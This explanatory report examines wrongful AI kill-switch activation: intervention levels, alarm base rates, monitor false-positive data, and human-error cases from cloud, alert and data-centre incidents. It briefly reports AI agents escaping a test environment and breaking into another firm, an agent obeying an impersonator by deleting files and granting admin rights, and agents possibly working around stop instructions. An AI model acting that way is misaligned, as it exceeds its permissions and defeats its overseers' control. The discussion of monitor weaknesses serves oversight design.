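# Wrongful activation of AI kill switches: false alarms, human error, malicious triggering and the safeguards against them

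## What is an AI kill switch, and what counts as misusing one?

An AI kill switch is any mechanism that rapidly stops or restricts an AI system. The term covers a range of actions rather than a single button, including blocking one customer's account, withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it, and cutting the electricity to a building full of computers. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, quotes the Stanford legal researcher Eran Kahana, who prefers the phrase "an ecosystem of actions". A trigger is whatever sets off a kill switch, whether a signal, a decision or an order. A trigger-holder is a person or body able or entitled to set off a kill switch, such as an engineer on night duty or a government department.

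The issue became pressing in 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), to take two models offline worldwide. In July, AI agents at its rival OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. By late September, members of Congress had introduced several bills on emergency shutdown, and California's governor, who had vetoed a kill-switch mandate nearly two years earlier, had told an expert panel to study the idea, The Indian Express (2026) reported.

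Businesses now build their daily work around particular AI models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that a kill switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause economic harm.

### The levels at which a stop can act

Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Running a model to answer requests is called inference. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents and performs inference there, and customers send requests over the internet. This arrangement is the easiest to stop because the company that runs the servers can refuse further requests. The developer can't use this method to stop a copy running on someone else's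 laptop. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that anyone who wanted to switch it all off would first have to find it.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, sort the possibilities by "intervention level", from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the stop, who need not own or have developed the AI system. Each also offers a range of actions, some surgical and some blunt. Applied to a hosted model that runs on rented servers, the scheme looks roughly like this:

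| Level | Who controls the stop | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer, or a customer for its own agents | Halt one request or session | Suspend a whole company's account |
| Model service | The developer | Stop one job | Withdraw the model from all users |
| Network | Network operators and security staff | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
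| Cloud | The company that rents out the servers | Reduce one customer's share of AI chips | Suspend that customer and everything it runs |
| Chip | The data-centre operator or, in proposed designs, whoever licenses the chips | Disconnect one chip | Withhold licences from a whole class of chips |
| Data-centre power | The data-centre operator | Unplug one server | Cut power to the building |

Working switches already exist at the account and cloud levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text) or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Cloud providers also routinely suspend customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026)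 places this practice at the practical end of a spectrum and enforcement inside the chip, which "remains largely theoretical", at the other end.

Under the chip proposals, a system would shut down when it stops receiving permission to run, rather than when someone sends a stop command. In the "operating licence" design that the Center for a New American Security put forward in 2024, a chip would run only with valid authorisation. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a similar idea to Hall, in which the system operates only if a message arrives from the authorities every minute. A broken cable could therefore stop the system as easily as a decision to withhold the message.

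A halt can also be triggered without an incident. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable capability levels, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, that would set off required responses, including a halt to development. It lists chip kill switches among the controls a data centre might have.

Broader actions do more collateral damage, but breadth alone is not a sign of misuse. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking an address or restricting an account may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may call for several broad interventions at once. They recommend that anyone issuing a shutdown order ask where the incident originates, what the least disruptive effective measure is, who controls that measure and how to verify that it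 worked. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a data company, argues that halting every system to stop one agent can do more damage than the agent would have done, because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure.

### Detecting, deciding, executing

Saying that somebody "triggered" a kill switch doesn't distinguish between detecting an emergency, deciding to act on it, and executing the stop. OpenAI's arrangements for its own research separate these acts.

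OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a detection system that starts with classifiers, automated detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

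OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced the separate system of the same name that carries out stop instructions in November 2026. Every research job has an identifier, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the inference software checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop instruction removes that permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the change can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because of a caching layer that handles the volume of requests. The research program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has other means of taking down its public services.

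Any of the three acts can go wrong on its own: a detector can fire at harmless activity, staff can misread a correct alarm, or an operator can stop the wrong job. A stop can even happen without detection or decision. Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that it denies all inference requests if the service itself becomes unavailable, so an outage in the safety system would halt every connected research job. OpenAI presumably accepts this risk so that models never run unsupervised.

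The 35 seconds cover only execution. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions, so outsiders cannot judge how well the first two steps work. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga made the same complaint about a commercial product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*: "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides the decision into three questions: who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

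### Two opposite errors

A shutdown is wrongful if there is no real emergency, or if it is broader or longer than the emergency requires. The opposite error is a missed or late shutdown in a real emergency. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders went past without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure people on the steps.

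Most of the recorded harm from AI so far involves systems that were not stopped. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, the system was not stopped. That figure overstates the number of missed shutdowns, since in some of those cases no stop was possible. It also can't be used to estimate how common wrongful shutdowns are, because a database of harms caused by AI is unlikely to include many systems that were switched off while doing nothing wrong.

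A lower threshold for stopping an AI system catches more emergencies but produces more false alarms, and expensive false alarms make people slower to stop the system next time. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) raised this concern early. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay, and Meta its science model Galactica, with little hesitation, but companies might become less willing to pull a model that many other products depend on. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation made much the same point to Hall in 2026, saying that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives work against using it.

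### Four routes to a wrongful shutdown

In a hypothetical case, a company hosts one model for several thousand customers. A hospital group uses it to sort incoming referrals by urgency, and a bank uses it to screen payments for fraud. One afternoon the service stops working for both, though no emergency required it. The outage could have four quite different causes.

The first possibility is a false positive, in which a detector or assessor reports an emergency that does not exist. The bank's security staff have been legitimately using the model to test their own defences, and their requests look like an intruder's. The developer's classifier flags them, and the people on call suspend the service because they cannot determine in time whether the requests are malicious. The fault lay in detection, since the people on call followed their rules and the switch worked.

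Human error can also cause a wrongful shutdown. For example, one of the bank's agents gets stuck in a loop and sends the same query thousands of times. The engineer on duty rightly decides to suspend that agent, but picks the wrong line from a list and suspends the model for everyone, which also stops the hospital's referrals. The fault was real and correctly detected, but the shutdown is wrongful because it affected far more than the faulty agent. People can also make mistakes when deciding whether to shut a model down, for instance by taking a drill for a real emergency.

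In malicious triggering, an attacker has a reason to want the system shut down. Suppose a gang wants the bank's fraud screening disabled for an hour. It can send the model requests that imitate a cyberattack until the developer's own alarm goes off, or it can steal an engineer's login and give the stop command itself. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need a stolen login. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger took on the display name of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to stop. Without checking who he was, the agent erased its files, gave him administrator rights and shut down.

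The remaining route is authorised misuse, in which someone with lawful authority to trigger the switch acts on inadequate evidence or for an improper purpose. For example, an official might read one unverified report that the model helped someone break into a water company, and order the service shut down for all customers without asking whether blocking a single account would be enough. Or the official might know that the evidence is weak and act anyway because the developer has fallen out with the government. In both cases, a technical check on the switch would find no fault, because no sensor malfunctioned, no one forged a command and the engineers carried out the order correctly.

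Only the gang and the official have misused a kill switch. "Wrongful shutdown" describes a result, while "misuse" describes conduct. An official who orders a stop on strong evidence that later proves mistaken has caused a wrongful shutdown but has not misused the power. Acting out of spite is misuse, even if the shutdown happens to stop a real emergency. The distinction matters because, as Nitzberg told Hall, people may have to decide before they have all the information. If every mistaken stop counted as misuse, they would have good reason to wait for certainty, and would miss shutdowns that were needed. Adequate evidence is harder to define. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez finds that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

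A justified shutdown can also become wrongful if it continues after its cause is gone. If the developer stops the service for good reason at noon and removes the cause by two o'clock, keeping the service off into the evening is wrongful.

### After the restart

Switching off a hosted model does not damage it, since the weights stay in storage and the developer can resume inference when it chooses. This is the best argument for stopping a model on weak evidence, because a wrongful shutdown may interrupt service for an afternoon, while a missed one may allow irreversible harm.

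The argument holds for the model but is much weaker for the work that depends on it. While the invented service is down, the bank must either hold its payments or let them through unscreened, and a referral that the model would have marked as urgent waits in a queue. Restoring the service does not undo the delay to the patient's care. Stopping an agent can also leave work half-finished. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, distinguishes a soft pause, which suspends one task so that it can resume later, from a hard stop, which cuts connections and revokes access at once. If an agent has a rollback mechanism, stopping it mid-transaction may lose only some of that transaction's data. Many deployed agents lack one, according to Perez.

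In some settings, stopping a system can itself be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the simple case for an off switch assumes that people can interrupt a dangerous activity "without creating an even greater hazard". An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in sequence. An AI system that supports an essential service may need to be shut down with the same care.

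The harm from a wrongful shutdown therefore depends on how well customers have prepared as well as on how fast the developer restores the model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can spread their investment over many models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. If a model goes offline for an hour, a big bank can switch to a second supplier, but a small clinic's referrals could stop.

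## How often would an automatic trigger fire when nothing is wrong?

When emergencies are rare, an automatic trigger can catch nearly all of them, rarely err in quiet periods, and still be wrong almost every time it fires. Quiet periods so outnumber emergencies that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are emergencies.

Suppose a detector checks an AI service at regular intervals, and one interval in a million contains a real emergency. (All the numbers here are invented.) The detector catches 99% of emergencies. Its false positive rate, the share of quiet intervals in which it raises an alarm, is 0.1%. A billion intervals will contain about 1,000 emergencies, of which the detector catches 990. It also raises false alarms in 0.1% of the 999,999,000 quiet intervals, or 999,999 of them. Of the just over a million alarms in total, about one in 1,000 is real.

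Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly. If p is the base rate (how often emergencies occur), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

probability that an alarm is real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When f is much larger than p, this is close to dp/f, so the result depends mostly on how the base rate compares with the false positive rate. Better detection barely changes it:

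| Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | about 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% | 0.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.001% | about 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.0001% | about 1 in 2 |

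How often emergencies and false alarms happen also depends on the length of a period. If the detector checks once a minute, the rates in the first row mean a real emergency about every two years and a false alarm more than once a day. If it checks once an hour, they mean an emergency about once a century and a false alarm every six weeks.

An alarm that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 has still raised the probability of an emergency a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in 1,000. That is a good reason to investigate, but not to switch anything off. If a second, equally accurate detector confirms the alarm, the probability rises to about one in two. Designs that require several detectors to agree (m-out-of-n voting) rely on this gain, which shrinks if the same harmless event sets them all off. Whether even odds justify a shutdown depends on how much harm waiting would do.

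### What nobody knows

All three inputs are missing for AI emergencies. The base rate is the hardest to get, because there have been few serious incidents, people disagree about which ones count, and developers replace their models too often for last year's record to be much help in predicting next year's. Developers can estimate the detection rate only by staging emergencies, which may not resemble real ones.

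A developer can estimate the false positive rate by running a detector on ordinary traffic and counting the alarms, but proving that the rate is very low takes a lot of harmless traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to certify an alarm threshold. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 cases. By the same formula, a rate of one in a million would take about three million. A single service checked once a minute would need nearly six years to produce that many, and consecutive checks on one service are hardly independent. The guarantee also no longer holds if the traffic changes.

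### Published rates for AI monitors

The nearest available evidence comes from monitors that block individual replies. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and stop the reply if they find it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a new version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system processed real traffic without ordinarily affecting users. The earlier paper on the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also reports tests on chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks, MMLU and the much harder GPQA. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads.

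| Source | What was counted | Traffic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, on the 2025 system | All queries refused | Live customer traffic | 0.38% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on the 2026 system | All queries refused | Live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Harmless questions flagged | MMLU chemistry | 1.50% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Harmless questions flagged | GPQA chemistry | 26.05% |
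| Gao | Cases with an alarm on a safe attempt, at a threshold meant to give 10% | AgentDojo, ten attempts per case | 18.7–20.0% |

The two rates for live traffic count every refusal, including the correct ones. If the 2026 system refused 0.05% of all queries, it wrongly refused at most that share, and presumably less.

The chemistry results show how much the rate of false alarms depends on who is asking. The same kind of classifier flagged harmless questions about 17 times as often on the harder benchmark, so research chemists might see many more false alarms than the average customer. Larger classifiers generally did better, which the paper takes as a sign that the smaller ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough. Rates also vary between versions of the same design. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of live traffic, about a fifth of the rate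 published the year before.

Google found a related problem with probes, which are detectors that use little compute and read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. A developer's measured error rate may therefore no longer hold if customers start pasting in whole code libraries.

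### Why a rate for one reply does not carry over to a whole model

A 0.05% refusal rate is tolerable when a false alarm blocks one answer, but the same detector would be useless if a single flag suspended the whole model. If each check has an independent probability p of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao applies this to agents, which may trip a monitor at many points in one task. A 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64.2% over twenty. At 0.05% per query, the probability is 39% after 1,000 queries and over 99% after 10,000, so a popular model would be suspended almost as soon as it came online.

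Real alarms cluster, so the independence assumption is too simple. Without it, the probability of at least one false alarm in n queries can be anywhere from p, the rate per query, to n times p (or 100%, if that is smaller). A sensible developer would set the trigger to respond to a pattern, such as a jump in flags across many accounts within an hour, rather than to a single flag. That trigger would have its own false positive rate, which the developer would have to measure separately.

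A correct flag may not mean an emergency either. When a classifier rightly detects a request for help with a weapon, it blocks the reply, which ends the danger from that reply. An early warning may also fall well short of a reason to act. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, but the system as a whole refuses only 0.05%, or roughly one query for every 110 the probe flags.

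A monitor can perform well on average across all thresholds and still fail at the strict thresholds a shutdown trigger needs. One of Gao's monitors gave unsafe attempts higher scores than safe ones about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The experiment used a small model and a benchmark, with slightly fewer unsafe cases than its design required, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

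### Signals that look alike

A more accurate detector helps only if its input contains enough evidence to tell whether something is wrong. In the earlier bank example, the security tests differed from an intrusion only in that the bank had permitted them, and that fact may not appear anywhere in the conversation. Gao sets out this limit formally. A model computes its internal activity from its input, so a monitor reading that activity can't learn anything the full input doesn't contain. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the test is authorised doesn't solve the problem, because an intruder can type it too, so someone has to check with the bank.

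A malfunction can look like loss of control. If an operator tells an agent to stop and it runs for another ten minutes, the stop message may have been stuck in a queue, or a recovery script may have restarted the agent each time it halted. The agent may also have received the instruction and worked around it. The activity log might look the same at first, and engineers may need hours to find the cause. Cutting off that one agent is sensible in any of these cases. The risk of a wrongful shutdown arises when deciding whether to withdraw the model from everyone. That could be justified if the model evades instructions, but a faulty script concerns only one customer.

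Demonstrations are also ambiguous, because they can prove that a model has an ability without showing that the ability is new. A researcher might show that a newly released model can find a serious flaw in widely used software, but an older model given the same instructions, or a free tool, might find it too. The researcher may also have shown only the one success out of fifty attempts. An official deciding whether to withdraw the model would have to run the same task on the alternatives to learn whether the ability is new. If the official fears an attack, they may not want to wait for the results.

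### How the nuclear industry reduced its unplanned shutdowns

Nuclear power has data on unwanted automatic stops. A reactor trip, or scram, is a sudden shutdown triggered automatically or by an operator, usually by rapidly inserting the control rods that damp the nuclear reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 494 trips in 1984 (*Trends and Patterns Report of Unplanned Reactor Trips*, 1985). A later series from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, falls from 285 in 1988 to 48 in 2019 (*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry*, 2020). The two sources may define trips differently, but that can't explain so large a fall. The median reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and by 2000 the median had been zero for three years running.

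Many unplanned trips follow a real fault, such as the loss of a pump that feeds water to the steam system, and are not false alarms. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (2012), Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues examined 383 US trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and judged that a better system or process might have prevented 96. The controls for the water supply caused about a quarter of those 96.

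The protection system itself caused 16 of the 96, mostly during maintenance or testing. In half of the 16 cases, a component had failed and a technician then put another channel into its tripped state for a routine test. Together, the two triggered the system as a real emergency would. In five cases, nobody knew that half of the trip condition was already present. Quinn and colleagues suggest an automatic indicator for such half-trips, so that staff can repair the failed part before they test another channel. Tests keep a safety system reliable but can also set it off, so they also suggest testing less often where risk analysis allows it.

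Emergency systems other than the reactor trip had a worse record at nuclear plants. The NRC studied their activations from the second half of 1984 and found that most were unnecessary. It recommended reducing equipment failures, mistakes during testing and electrical noise.

The industry reduced trips largely by removing their causes. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a 1985 conference paper, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, sent teams to the plants with the fewest scrams. Reactors of similar design and age had very different records, so plants with more scrams could learn from those with fewer. The teams compiled more than 100 measures covering design, training, testing and maintenance. NEI also attributes some of the reduction to work on single-point vulnerabilities, places where the failure of one part can shut down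 the plant. NEI represents the industry and has an interest in making it look good, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) also reports that safety systems activate less than once per reactor per year, excluding tests.

This improvement depended on hundreds of trips a year at broadly similar machines, and engineers could study a report on each trip. Developers of AI kill switches have far fewer events to learn from, and the systems these switches protect change much faster.

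### The circuit breaker that may have sped up a crash

The calculations so far assume that the switch does not affect what it monitors. That assumption can fail when people know the threshold, as may have happened in China's stock market in January 2016.

Chinese regulators introduced a circuit breaker, an automatic halt to trading, at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the breaker halted trading at about 13:13, according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). Prices fell again after the pause, and the market closed early. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016) reported that on Thursday trading first halted at 9:42 and the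 market closed at around 10:00, half an hour after opening. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker, saying that it had amplified the market's volatility.

Economists call the suspected mechanism the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop soon has a reason to sell now, because selling later may be impossible. If enough investors do this, their selling pushes the index to the threshold. The Chinese rules may have strengthened the effect by setting the thresholds close together. When the market reopened after the first halt, it was only two percentage points from closing for the day.

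Both theory and data offer support for this account. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a breaker. In their model, volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and they report that their data fit this prediction. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few Chinese stocks that reached their individual upper price limits during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold. This is suggestive, but stocks hitting their upper limits are an odd sample for studying panic selling. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, which studied the two days directly, concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and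 delayed price adjustment.

However, one test of the two Chinese thresholds found no sign that the market was more likely to reach 7% once it had touched 5%. Research on a related device, price limits on single stocks and contracts, had already produced mixed results before the crash. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, and a study of US Treasury bond futures that found prices tended to reverse instead. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on individual Chinese stocks calmed trading.

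The breaker operated for only four trading days and fired on two of them, and the market might have plunged without it. The magnet effect could plausibly explain why the second closure came so quickly, but four days of data are too little to show how much of the fall the breaker caused.

The mechanism works only if people can see a threshold approaching and gain by acting before others do. Both conditions could hold for an AI service. If a developer announced that it would suspend a model once a certain kind of traffic passed a set level, customers who saw the level rising might rush their remaining jobs through, and that extra traffic could trigger the suspension.

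## How do people set off a shutdown by mistake?

A person can cause a wrongful shutdown even when every detector works. An engineer may type the wrong command, mistake a drill for a real emergency or press a stop button by accident. Such errors are ordinary, and how much harm they do depends largely on the system's design. The clearest examples come from cloud storage, public warning systems and data centre power supplies, and none of them involved an AI system.

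### A mistyped command

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) holds data for other companies and for many of Amazon's own cloud products. On 28 February 2017, its staff were investigating why the S3 billing system was running slowly. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, an authorised team member ran a command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time to remove a small number of servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed a larger set.

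Those servers supported two other parts of S3. One is the index, which records where every object in the region is stored and which S3 needs for every request to read, list, save or delete. The other allocates space for new objects and can't work without the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon had not carried out in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much since then that the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. The service returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. Other Amazon products that relied on S3 failed too, and some had a backlog to clear after S3 recovered. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the dashboard's controls depended on S3.

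The engineer had permission to run the command and was following an established playbook, so checking logins or writing better instructions would probably not have helped. The fault lay in the tool, which let one person remove too much capacity too quickly. Amazon changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity. It also brought forward work on dividing the index into smaller units, so that a future failure would affect less of the service and be faster to recover from.

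A stop command for an AI service could have similar limits. In the earlier example, an engineer who meant to suspend one of the bank's agents suspended the whole model. If the tool had required further approval to suspend more than a few customers, the engineer would have noticed the mistake. But the same limit would also hinder someone who needed to stop everything.

The S3 outage also suggests that a developer may not be able to bring a hosted model back as soon as it chooses. The weights survive a shutdown, but the surrounding systems have to restart in the right order, and a company that has never practised a full restart may not know how long that takes.

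### A drill taken for a real attack

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had been running missile drills without warning its staff. That morning the night supervisor decided to hold one at the 8 a.m. shift change, because it was a difficult time to respond. The incoming supervisor was told about the drill but thought it was only for the officers going home, and so was not in position to supervise the new shift. The night supervisor then phoned the new shift's warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise,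 exercise", but departed from the agency's script by including the sentence "This is not a drill."

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | Three warning officers hear the recording on a speakerphone |
| 8:07 | One of them sends a live alert to the whole state |
| 8:08 | That officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
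| 8:10 | The director tells Pacific Command that there is no launch, which it already knew |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission of the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | The agency calls the federal emergency agency, FEMA, about the correct message code |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

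The other officers realised it was an exercise. The officer who sent the alert said in a written statement that they heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believed the threat was real. They refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley left open the possibility that the officer knew it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident.

The two versions call for different safeguards. The software listed live and test messages in the same drop-down menu, under the same login, and showed the same prompt before sending either, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" An officer who had picked the live message by accident would naturally click yes, expecting to send a test. A warning that the message would go to every phone in Hawaii might have stopped them, but it would not have stopped an officer who believed a missile was coming. In that case the best safeguard would have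 been to consult the colleagues in the same room, who knew it was an exercise, but the agency did not require anyone to do so.

After the false alert, the agency required two officers to validate every alert and test, and asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) lists the FCC's later recommendations, which include a prompt with specific wording and closer supervision of unannounced drills. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

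That delay is the more surprising failure, because the agency's director knew of the error within two minutes. The software's cancel function only told other equipment to stop repeating the alert. It couldn't withdraw messages already received or send an all-clear. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction procedure and no message ready. Once staff reached FEMA, everyone on the call agreed on the right code in 45 seconds. Most of the 38 minutes went on informing people one by one, then choosing and preparing a correction. The agency has since written a template for corrections. An AI developer could likewise decide before any shutdown who may restart the service and what to tell its customers.

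A false alarm can also weaken the response to the next real one. Lisa Fowlkes, who headed the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018) that the alert had damaged the credibility of emergency messages. The FCC later required broadcasters and others who carry alerts to report a false one within 24 hours of learning of it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. Such reports let other operators learn from a mistake. Outsiders have much less information about AI shutdowns, so it is hard to tell how often a developer has stopped a service, an agent or an account by mistake.

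### The button by the door

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, which cuts the electricity to a room or zone when people are in danger. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a typical arrangement, with a button under a protective cover at each exit door of the server room. Someone escaping a fire can easily reach a button there, but people also expect to find the button that opens the door in the same place. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), a presentation on data-centre reliability, notes that people have confused the two. Since 2011 the US electrical code has allowed operators to put the power-off button outside the computer room, but older installations remain.

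A cover over the switch doesn't always prevent an accidental shutdown. In *Don’t Push That Button*, the online backup company Backblaze describes a security guard who entered its data centre one evening and let the door slam. The jolt opened the cover on the power-off switch, which set off an alarm but didn't cut the power. Trying to silence the alarm, the guard pressed the button and cut the electricity to the whole zone. Power was back within half an hour, but Backblaze wanted to check more than 5,000 hard drives before it resumed full service, and it expected the work to last until the following evening. The company decided against locking the switches because a locked switch would be useless in an emergency. Instead, it looked for ways to speed up its checks.

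On 29 August 2021, about forty minutes after a brief dip in the electricity supply, someone pressed an emergency power-off button at the New York subway's control centre. The governor's office said that the press "might have been" accidental, since the plastic guard was missing, according to NBC New York's *That Aug. 29 Outage That Crippled Subways?*. Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that the outage stopped half the system. Staff did not reset the breakers for 84 minutes, and restoring every system took another 45. Two engineering firms that reviewed the incident blamed the long delay on poor organisation of maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring the building's power, and recommended fixing both.

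Good figures on how often people press these buttons by accident are hard to find. Ponemon Institute's *National Survey on Data Center Outages* (2010) questioned 453 people responsible for data centres in the United States. Of the 80% who said they knew what had caused at least some of their outages, 51% cited "accidental EPO/human error" (EPO means emergency power off). EC&M's *Ponemon Survey Finds Data Center Outages Still an Issue* reports 48% in a follow-up survey. But the category combines accidental presses with every other human mistake, so accidental presses might account for most of those answers or hardly any. Respondents could also name several causes. The sponsor, Emerson Network Power, sold equipment meant to prevent outages.

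### Trusting an alarm too readily

Operators can also do what they intend but misjudge the situation. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for other evidence. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied it in airline pilots flying simulated flights. The paper distinguishes errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the automation did not report it, from errors of commission, such as acting on a false report. An operator who makes an error of commission can shut down a healthy system.

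Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which the cockpit's alert system gave pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flights of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

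If AI operators behave the same way, a developer will not learn much by asking them what they would do in an emergency. The developer would have to run realistic drills, and someone might mistake a drill for a real emergency.

How a system presents information also affects the decision. In a separate experiment reported by Aviation Today, 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews using electronic ones. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

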